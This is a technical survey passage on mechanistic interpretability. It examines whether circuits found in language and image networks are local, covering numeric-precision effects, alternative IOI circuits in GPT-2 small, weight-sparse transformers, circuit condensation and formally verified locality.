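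Rounding can change what a model writes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with seven or eight billion parameters on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Each model always output the most likely token, so in theory its answers should have been identical across the 12 set-ups. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant digits, one reasoning model's accuracy varied across set-ups with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points on a set of competition maths problems and about 1 point on another maths benchmark. In float32, which keeps about seven digits, the standard deviations were 0 and 0.12 points respectively.

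In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured activations in three models with four to eight billion parameters. In bfloat16, changing only the batch size shifted the activations at the end of the prompt by about 1%. These shifts had no consistent direction and barely grew from layer to layer. The first generated token changed for 2.1% of prompts, and by the 20th token the two runs had diverged for 25% of prompts. In float32, the tokens never diverged.

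Neither study tested a circuit or showed that errors outside one caused the changes. Rounding affects components inside and outside a circuit together, so it isn't an out-of-circuit intervention in the usual sense. A 1% error is also very small. In the example with writes of 3 and 4, increasing the outside write by 1% would lower the circuit's signal only from 0.600 to 0.596.

Near-ties between tokens are a simpler explanation for the first difference in the text. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, the two leading tokens had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%, so almost any error could reverse their order. GPT-2 small's 35-to-1 preference for "Mary" is much harder to reverse. Once two runs produce different tokens, they continue from different text, which also makes their later activations differ.

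Khatri's results for probes (small classifiers applied to a model's activations) support this explanation. The probes' classifications changed in 0.076% of cases at the end of the prompt, where both runs had processed the same text, and in 12.9% of cases where the generated tokens differed.

To test the claim about circuits, researchers could record the rounding differences between two runs on the same text and add them to the outside components only, then to the circuit only, using float32 for everything else. If the outside errors alone changed the circuit's output by more than the effect threshold, the claim would be right for that circuit. Rounding also sets a practical minimum for the threshold, because researchers can't test for an effect smaller than the variation between two runs of the same experiment unless they average over enough prompts or use higher precision.

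### Which effects count against a circuit?

An effect from outside the circuit counts against it only if the effect occurs at activations that the stated inputs can produce, unless the locality claim explicitly covers extreme values. Omitted attention mechanisms are the clearest failures, because they can determine the answer on an ordinary prompt. If a neuron responds only outside its normal range, the intervention was unnatural. Effects through normalisation or shared directions may or may not count against the circuit, depending on how much the outside component writes and which features are active together.

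| Route | Check | Counts against the circuit | Shows only an unnatural intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Keep the lengths from the clean run | The effect disappears, and the stream had a normal length before the check | The effect disappears, but the stream was longer than on any normal input |
| Attention | Keep the attention patterns from the clean run | The effect disappears, and normal inputs produce similar shifts in attention | The effect disappears, but no normal input produces such a shift |
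| Shared directions | Remove the part of the outside write that lies along directions the circuit reads | The effect disappears, and the write had a normal size and occurred with its usual companions | The effect disappears, but the write was too large or the combination never occurs |
| Nonlinear units | Reduce the intervention until all later units are within their normal ranges | The effect remains | The effect disappears |
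| Replacement model | Repeat the intervention in the original model with nothing frozen | A normal-sized change in an omitted part alters the output | The output changes only after an extreme intervention |

A change far from the circuit can reduce the logit difference through normalisation without ever changing the preferred name. In that case, the circuit still explains the choice of name but not the model's confidence in it.

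Freezing can itself create unnatural activations. In the example with an outside write of 12, the stream has a length of 12.4, so dividing it by the old length of 5 gives later components a vector about 2.5 times as long as normal. This may activate units that the original intervention did not affect. The check is therefore most reliable for small interventions. For larger ones, it helps to repeat the check at several sizes and see whether the share of the effect that disappears stays roughly the same.

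## Can the rest of the network contain another working circuit?

Components outside a circuit can disturb it or compensate for its loss, and they might also be able to do the whole task themselves. Wang and colleagues described two parallel circuits only as a hypothetical case, but researchers have since searched for second circuits, first in toy networks and then in language models.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

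*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* treats an explanation as a circuit plus an interpretation, which assigns a logic gate to each neuron in the circuit. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR. The experimenters ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits always gave the right answer. These had an average of 536 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

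A neuron can have several interpretations because its activation is continuous, and the gate it implements depends on the threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.1 when both of its inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. It is an OR gate if the threshold is 0.3 and an AND gate if the threshold is 0.7.

Starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that respond to interventions in the same way didn't give a unique answer either. The experimenters tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

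The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. The median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to about 910,000 with five, even though this counts only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

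The 85 circuits found in the XOR network can overlap, and a larger one can contain a smaller one, so they are not necessarily 85 separate mechanisms. The criterion was also lenient, because a circuit only had to give the right answers when run alone, with no test of the effect of the neurons it left out. In the other XOR experiments, tests of the surrounding neurons favoured one circuit among several that had tied. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests requiring a causal justification for every omission, though it adds that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

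### Two IOI circuits that share 96 edges

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits for the same task in GPT-2 small. (The paper on AND, OR and ADDER gates is a separate one, whose first author also has the surname Chen.) Their search gives every edge *e* an adjustable number *l<sub>e</sub>*, which the function σ turns into a value between 0 and 1 that represents how likely the search is to keep the edge. Gradient descent then adjusts these numbers to find a small set of edges that does the task with all other edges set to zero. After finding one circuit *R*, they search again with an added penalty:

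$$\mathcal L_{\text{overlap}}(R)=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e)$$

where *E* is the set of all edges. The penalty discourages the search from reusing edges of *R* but doesn't forbid it. For IOI, this produced two circuits:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of the model's edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of its complement | 46.2% | 45.8% |

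Accuracy is the share of sentences on which the right name gets a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either, or 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, roughly half as many, though Chen and colleagues call the overlap close to chance. On eight other tasks, the pairs of circuits shared 5–11% of their edges, and every circuit scored above 91%.

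The two circuits differ much more in their connections than in their components. Each IOI circuit uses about 70% of the model's heads and MLP layers, and the two sets of components overlap by 64%, so intervening on a whole head would often affect both circuits.

Accuracy is also a lenient measure of faithfulness. A circuit with a logit difference of 0.1 on every sentence would score 100%, even though the full model's average difference is 3.56.

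### Why does the complement fail?

The complement of A contains 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges, yet it does no better than guessing. So a complement can fail even when there is another mechanism, such as B, outside the circuit. The complement of A may fail because it includes about 30,000 edges that belong to neither circuit, or because it lacks the 96 edges that A and B share.

Extra components can make a working circuit fail. Suppose a network outputs *y* = *a* + *b* + *c*, with *a* = *b* = 1 and *c* = −1.5, and any positive output is the right answer. The full network outputs 0.5, and the circuits {*a*} and {*b*} each output 1 when run alone, so all three are right. Removing either *a* or *b* from the full network leaves −0.5, which is wrong. Judged by accuracy, {*a*} is sufficient and its removal destroys the behaviour, but the same is true of {*b*}. Changing outside components one at a time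 would show that {*a*} isn't local, since removing *b* reverses the full network's answer.

The search may also have favoured circuits whose complements fail. Its objective includes a term for completeness, which Chen and colleagues measure by the complement's accuracy. If that term rewards low accuracy, the complements fail partly because the search selected for failure.

Which edges are missing probably matters too. Chen and colleagues found that 11 of the edges shared by many independently discovered IOI circuits were enough for over 90% accuracy. They then searched these 11 exhaustively and found three that together reached 86.7% without the others. The three edges form a path from the input through the first MLP layer and head 10.7 to the output. Removing them from the other circuits lowered average accuracy to 52.3%. When Chen and colleagues barred the circuit search from using them,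 it no longer found any circuit above 80%.

If A includes these three edges, its complement lacks them, and the full model scores only 31.2% without them. That would explain why the complement fails. It would also make the 4.1% overlap less impressive, because overlap counts every edge equally, and two circuits can share very few edges but still share the ones that most affect the score.

For the same reason, a small intersection among many circuits is weak evidence against a common core. Across 20 IOI searches with the penalty, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. But even if each search had a 90% chance of keeping each core edge, only about 12% of the core would appear in all 20 circuits. If the circuits overlapped only by chance, no edges would appear in all 20.

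### What the three-edge circuit shows

Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are not essential. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more. The search can also avoid all three if it treats the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks.

The second argument is weak, because splitting the task makes it much easier. In sentences like "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to", the right answer is always the first name. A circuit tested only on this order could copy the first name without detecting that "John" occurs twice. It would then fail on "When John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to".

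The removal results are also surprising. Removing any two of the edges lowers accuracy to between 31% and 32%. Once the edge from head 10.7 to the output is gone, the head can affect the output only through the few components after it, yet also removing the head's input from the first MLP layer then reduces accuracy from 99.8% to 31.6%. This result is worth replicating.

Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, so in the intact model it lowers the right name's logit. In the three-edge circuit it is the only component that writes to the output, so it must give the right name the higher logit. This is probably because the circuit omits the edges that determine where the head attends. The head would then spread its attention evenly and lower each name's logit in proportion to how often the name occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "Mary" would end up with the higher logit. If so, the three-edge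 circuit can do the task, but it uses this head differently from the intact model.

Chen and colleagues say that, unlike backup heads, their alternative circuits are already active when the model runs normally. But their main evidence comes from running each circuit with all other edges set to zero, which shows only that the circuit can do the task. If circuit B were a complete second mechanism working independently in the intact model, the model should still do the task after circuit A is removed, unless the remaining edges interfere.

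They support their view with a proof that different circuits with the same behaviour should exist. A network has so many possible subgraphs that, if we round each one's effect on the output to a point on a grid, two with few edges in common must land on the same point. The proof treats effects as additive and ignores normalisation. More importantly, the counting argument shows only that the two subgraphs match each other. The proof gets from there to a match with the full model by assuming that pruning changes the model's logits very little, which is close to assuming that the circuits are faithful.

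### Different circuits, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines whether circuits with different edges do different computations. The task is to copy from a repeated sequence, such as predicting "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The experimenters kept the task fixed and varied how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with three token samples per condition, which produced 75 circuits.

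Circuits from the same band overlapped by 39–80% on average, depending on the model, and circuits from different bands overlapped by 37–76%. Drawing new tokens from the same band therefore changed the circuit almost as much as moving to a different band.

To test whether edges found in only one band specifically helped that band, the experimenters added them to the edges common to all five conditions. On average, the added edges improved accuracy on other bands 81–97% as much as on their own. The extra improvement on their own band, 1.6–2.9 percentage points, was statistically significant under resampling but not under mean ablation, and it nearly vanished under zero ablation. The zero-ablation result is less informative because the larger models barely worked under it. Only 1–2% of the band-specific edges appeared in all three samples.

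The edges common to all conditions recovered 14–71% of the circuits' accuracy, but the larger set shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% in every model except the smallest. The bands' internal activations were also interchangeable in patching tests. These results suggest that ACDC finds the same mechanism each time, along with a varying set of less important edges.

These tests can detect when mechanisms differ. As a control, the experimenters trained small transformers to copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In the six models where ablations had confirmed that the two rules used different components, the tests found structural and functional differences. On the copying task, the tests could still have missed advantages below about 1.3–2.6 percentage points, and they did not look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

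So two lists of edges can differ considerably without describing two mechanisms. A second mechanism could still exist, because the study did not deliberately search for one. Removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the rest, but this isn't conclusive, because removing one circuit also removes any edges it shares with another. In the IOI results for the largest Pythia model, the complement of one circuit typically contains nearly half of another circuit's edges, so the rest are removed with the first circuit.

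### A search that found almost nothing

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* reports a direct search for a second circuit. In each of four models, the experimenters removed the smallest circuit that had reached 85% faithfulness and searched the remaining edges with the same method, EAP-IG. They repeated the search after removing only the 20 highest-ranked edges. The table gives the highest faithfulness any new circuit reached and, for comparison, the faithfulness of the whole model without those 20 edges.

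| Model | New circuit after removing the first | New circuit after removing the top 20 | Whole model without the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.04% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.01% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.003% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

This is good evidence against a compact second circuit that uses none of the first circuit's connections. The last column suggests that the search failed because the whole model loses nearly all of the behaviour once the top 20 connections are removed. One of the highest-ranked connections runs from the input to the first MLP layer, and later components may get most of their information about the verb through it. If two circuits began with that connection, removing one circuit would disable the other.

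The study acknowledges that a different objective or dataset might reveal a backup mechanism, and that this mechanism could be much larger and less compact than the circuits the study looked for.

The result conflicts less with the IOI study than it first appears. The overlap penalty allowed B to reuse 96 edges of A, whereas the animacy search couldn't reuse any. When Chen and colleagues banned three edges, their search also failed on the full IOI task.

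### Able to do the task, or used for it?

The remaining disagreement comes partly from the replacement values. Zero ablation turns off outside components that work against the right answer, whereas under patching the circuit has to outweigh them. Chen and colleagues repeated two other IOI searches, changing one setting in each. They ran ACDC with either patching or zero ablation. They ran Edge Pruning, another method based on gradient descent, with patching throughout, but required the circuit to match either all of the model's predictions or only the right answer.

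| Search | Edges in every run | Edges in any run | Share in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, patching | 174 | 608 | 29% |
| ACDC, zero ablation | 302 | 6,951 | 4% |
| Edge Pruning, all predictions | 226 | 787 | 29% |
| Edge Pruning, right answer only | 35 | 644 | 5% |

The circuits were much more alike when they had to work alongside outside components or reproduce all of the model's predictions. Lenient requirements may therefore explain much of the apparent variety.

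The circuit found also depends on how the search selects edges. An optimised mask may combine edges in ways that the intact model never does, whereas EAP-IG scores each edge while the rest of the network is running. EAP-IG is therefore less likely to produce an artificial mechanism, but it can miss a dormant one. In the animacy study, searches on different samples of sentences gave circuits that overlapped by 80–100%. Two IOI optimisation runs that differed only in their random starting point, with no overlap penalty, gave circuits that overlapped by 18.5%.

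To find out whether GPT-2 small uses both A and B, an experimenter could leave the model intact and patch in values from a corrupted sentence, first on the 1,062 edges found only in A, then on the 1,193 found only in B, and then on both groups together. Random sets of the same size would serve as controls. The possible explanations predict different losses in the logit difference:

| Explanation | A's own edges | B's own edges | Both groups |
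|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses both circuits, and their effects add up | Large | Large | About the sum |
| Either circuit can replace the other | Small | Small | Large |
| The model uses only A | Large | Small | About the same as for A |
| The 96 shared edges do most of the work | Small | Small | Small |

Only the first two would show that the intact model has another working circuit available outside A. The first would also refute the claim that A is local, but the second would leave that claim true as long as A is working.

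A further control would run the same mask search on a Pythia checkpoint from before the model learned the task. If the search found accurate circuits there too, a circuit's accuracy in isolation would be weak evidence that a trained model uses it.

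## Can a network be trained, or a circuit proved, to be local?

Researchers can train a network so that fewer components take part in each behaviour, instead of measuring how much components outside a circuit matter in an existing network. They can also try to prove that no activations outside the circuit, within a stated range, change the output by more than a stated amount.

### Training with most weights at zero

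In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is non-zero, so each neuron reads from and writes to almost the whole residual stream. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes how a team at OpenAI trained transformers to predict Python code while removing most of these connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They began with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of non-zero weights, usually over the first half of training but over the first 80% for the largest, sparsest models. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero by the end.

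The team then wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. They searched for circuits made of very small nodes, including single neurons and single channels of an attention head. Each node had a switch, and turning it off replaced the node's output with its mean over the training data at every token position. Gradient descent set the switches to reach a target task loss of 0.15 with as few nodes as possible. That loss corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

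Pruning also tests sufficiency, because the circuit has to do the task while every other node is held at its mean. The team also rescaled and shifted the pruned model's logits because its confidence was often badly off, though they acknowledge that this may not be principled. A circuit that needs this correction lacks something that outside components supplied. To test necessity, they ablated the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, which severely damaged performance.

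At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. Its four central components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. That leaves at most 32 direct connections through which these components and the outside can affect each other. But the models still normalise the residual stream, so a large write from outside the circuit can weaken its signal even without a direct connection.

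The best evidence that components outside a circuit don't interfere with it comes from a circuit that determines whether the model closes one list bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and a second head applies a threshold to that average. If the model works this way, a very long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. The full, unpruned model made these mistakes, so the outside components didn't correct them. Dense models of similar ability made them too.

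A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability. The team had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. The circuits also don't fully meet the stricter standard of causal scrubbing, which allows any value from pretraining as a replacement.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that a substantial share of the non-zero ones have an understandable role, far more than in a dense control model. This could eventually let researchers tell what a connection outside the circuit does before intervening on it. But the same weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways, so understanding its role in one task doesn't show that it is irrelevant to another.

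A sparse model is also a different network from the dense models people use. To connect the two, the OpenAI team trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model. They changed a node in the sparse model that records the type of quote, then translated the change through a bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second example, about ending a line of code, worked less well. Both examples show that the translated change can affect the dense model, but they don't test whether the dense model's other components matter.

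### Condensing a circuit in an existing model

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, starts from an existing model and trains it to perform one behaviour through fewer edges. The original weights stay fixed. A small set of additional weights, called an adapter, does the learning. Each round has four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges with EAP-IG, the gradient-based method for estimating their effects.
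2. Close the lowest-ranked 30%.
3. Train the adapter so that the model's predictions through the remaining edges match those of the original model.
4. Keep the change if accuracy stays within five percentage points of the full model's and perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, rises by no more than 5% on a separate set of prompts. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut.

A closed edge carries a value from a corrupted prompt. If *a<sub>w</sub>* is component *w*'s output on the clean prompt and *ã<sub>w</sub>* its output on the corrupted one, a later component *r* receives

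$$x_r=\sum_{w}\big[z_{wr}\,a_w+(1-z_{wr})\,\tilde a_w\big]$$

where *z<sub>wr</sub>* is 1 for an open edge and 0 for a closed one. Training therefore rewards the model for doing the task despite corrupted signals from outside the circuit.

Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours in eight models, from GPT-2 small to models with about four billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the condensed circuit was smaller than the one EAP-IG found in the unmodified model, by a factor of 8.1 on average. A control used the same search without changing any weights, to check that training caused the reduction. The control circuits were larger than the condensed ones in 29 combinations, by a factor of 7.4 on average. The effect was also specific to the chosen behaviour. Condensing IOI made the IOI circuit found by an ordinary search about 16 times smaller, while the circuits for the other behaviours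 typically stayed the same size.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, condensation left 58 of 2,041 edges, compared with 256 for a frozen circuit of equal accuracy. Across all eight models, closing the condensed IOI circuit and leaving every other edge open reduced median accuracy from 99% to 52%, close to chance. Closing the same number of random edges left it at 98%. So the remaining edges could not do the task without the circuit, at least under this kind of ablation.

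However, the circuits were trained for one kind of replacement and may fail with another. Under mean ablation, docstring circuits with 64 edges in a Gemma model and 512 in a Llama model got every answer wrong. A circuit in a smaller Llama model still scored 92%. Frozen circuits were similarly fragile when a comparable share of edges was closed. A low edge count is evidence of locality only when the replacements come from matched corrupted prompts.

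### Does the altered model still compute in the same way?

Training a model to be local may change the computation researchers wanted to explain. Senthil Kumar tested this on IOI by swapping the information in the S-inhibition heads, the intermediate step that steers the model away from the repeated name. The algorithm Wang and colleagues proposed predicts which name each swap should produce. Each score is the median, over three runs, of the share of 200 prompt pairs where the prediction was right.

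| Part changed | Condensed circuit | Frozen circuit of equal accuracy | Unmodified GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads (intermediate variable) | 0.930 | 0.735 | 0.645 |
| Name movers (output variable) | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| Random heads, as a control for the intermediate variable | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Sham hypothesis from a different task | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The two controls show that neither an arbitrary swap nor an arbitrary hypothesis would score well. The condensed circuit follows the published algorithm most closely, but this doesn't make it the best description of GPT-2 small. The matched-change test requires an intervention to have the same effect in the circuit as in the full model, and the frozen circuit's 0.735 is closer to the unmodified model's 0.645 than the condensed circuit's score is. Condensation may have made the model fit the algorithm better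 than it originally did.

Circuit size also complicates the comparison. When Senthil Kumar cut the frozen circuit to the same number of edges as the condensed circuit, its performance fell to chance in two of three runs. In the third run it still worked, but scored 0.845 on the intermediate variable, compared with 0.965 for the condensed circuit.

Senthil Kumar first replies to the objection that the adapter learns to match the original model's whole set of predictions, because training on the right answers alone could teach it a new way to do the task. Across all runs, the condensed circuit chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test prompts. This agreement is weak evidence about the mechanism, since any two systems that are nearly always right will nearly always agree.

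The condensed circuit's confidence predicted the original model's errors better than the confidence of a frozen circuit of the same size in 10 of the 11 cases with enough errors to test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the median was 0.894 for condensed circuits and 0.645 for frozen ones. But frozen circuits at their full size reached 0.981, so a larger circuit with unchanged weights may be better if the main goal is to predict the original model's errors.

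The condensed circuits also use edges that were already important in the original models. Circuits found in those models contained a median of 100% of the condensed circuits' edges, compared with 8% expected by chance. Senthil Kumar acknowledges that this overlap can't show the edges still do the same computation, because their weights have changed. Edge counts also leave out any computation the adapter adds inside a head or MLP layer.

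The condensed IOI circuit also lacks some of the original mechanism. It has 24 heads, 17 of which are among the 26 that Wang and colleagues described. It has no previous token heads and omits three of the eight backup name movers. The trained models were also somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with a median perplexity increase of 9% on Wikipedia articles not used in training.

### From sampled values to every value in a range

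Neither kind of training guarantees that the outside components are harmless on inputs that nobody tested. Suppose an outside neuron adds 10 × max(0, *z* − 0.95) to the output, where *z* ranges from 0 to 1. The neuron has no effect over 95% of that range, but at *z* = 1 it adds 0.5. A test with 20 random values of *z* has about a 36% chance of missing the effect.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* replaces the samples with a proof. Let 𝒵 be a continuous region of inputs, and let 𝓗(𝒵) contain every set of activations that the outside components can take together as the input varies over 𝒵. For each reference input *x<sub>j</sub>*, the circuit *C* has to satisfy

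$$\big\|f_C(x_j\mid \bar C=\alpha)-f_G(x_j)\big\|\le\delta\qquad\text{for every }\alpha\in\mathcal H(\mathcal Z)$$

where *f<sub>G</sub>* is the full network's output, *f<sub>C</sub>* is the circuit's output with the outside components *C̄* set to α, and δ is the largest acceptable difference. The usual locality claim limits an average effect, whereas this guarantee limits the worst one, so increases and decreases can't cancel. It also excludes activations that no input in the region could produce. The combination of circuit and outside activations can still be unnatural, because the two come from different inputs.

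To check the guarantee, the method joins two copies of the network. The first runs in full on an unspecified input *z* from the region. The second runs the circuit on *x<sub>j</sub>* and takes the activations of components outside the circuit from the first copy. A verifier program then calculates upper and lower limits for the second copy's output over every *z* in the region. If the limits stay within δ of the full network's output on *x<sub>j</sub>*, the guarantee holds.

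The limits can be too loose to settle the question. For example, suppose two outside neurons both compute max(0, *z*), the network's output depends on their difference, and *z* ranges from −0.3 to 0.3. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.3, so treating them separately allows a difference anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3. If the verifier splits the range at zero, it finds that both neurons output 0 below zero and *z* above it, so the difference is always 0. Larger networks may need many such splits, and if the verifier runs out of time, the result is unknown.

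The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, as long as the verifier can prove that the smaller circuit still satisfies the guarantee. The experiments used four image networks, with a separate circuit for each batch of three images. The components are neurons in the digit network and filters (pattern detectors applied across the whole image) in the others. For comparison, the same search built circuits using ordinary zero or mean ablation.

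| Task | Components in the network | Average kept in the proved circuit | Zero-ablation circuits that met the guarantee | Mean-ablation circuits that met the guarantee | Average time to find a proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 65.6 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 90 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 34.3 | 38.0% | 40.5% | 48 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 17.0 | 58.0% | 55.7% | 12 minutes |
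| Position on a runway (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.4 | 57.1% | 63.3% | 3 minutes |

The ordinary searches took less than a second and found circuits of about the same size, but many of those circuits failed somewhere in the region. A proof can reveal a weakness that the usual ablations miss. But the guarantee can cover very little. The circuits for everyday objects left out only about six of the 72 filters, so they show that a few filters are unimportant for three images but give little evidence about whether a small circuit is enough.

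These networks are tiny by current standards, and none is a language model. The one for everyday objects has the most components, but the traffic-sign network appears to have the most parameters, about 273,000 judging by its layer sizes. GPT-2 small has about 124 million. Exact verification is NP-hard even for networks built from simple piecewise-linear units, so every known method can take a very long time in the worst case.

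### When adding a component can't break the circuit

In ordinary tests, a larger circuit can be less faithful than a smaller one. In the earlier network *y* = *a* + *b* − *c*, where every component is 1, the circuit {*a*} gives the right output, 1, but {*a*, *b*} gives 2. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies conditions that rule this out. The proof must cover a region of circuit inputs as well as outside values, the outside values must come from a region at least as large, and any mixture of possible activations must itself be possible.

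Under these conditions, an outside component's normal value is always one that the proof has already covered. Adding the component to the circuit only restricts it to that value, so the guarantee still holds. If *b* and *c* can each be 0 or 1, a sufficiently strict guarantee would reject {*a*} at the start, because setting *b* = 1 and *c* = 0 changes the output to 2. But the condition on mixtures is demanding, and the earlier pair of neurons whose normal activations fill a circle violates it.

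### Certifying the choice of components

*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead proves that the choice of components stays stable under a limited number of changes to the dataset used to find the circuit. The method uses 1,000 masks that delete parts of the data. In a further experiment on 100 classes of images, repeating the procedure with 40 random seeds gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.973, measured as shared components divided by all components in either circuit.

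The certificate makes it less likely that a component was left out of the circuit because of a few unusual examples, but it doesn't limit how much that component can affect the output. If a search method consistently overlooks a backup component, the certificate can still hold, because small changes to the data won't bring the component into the circuit.
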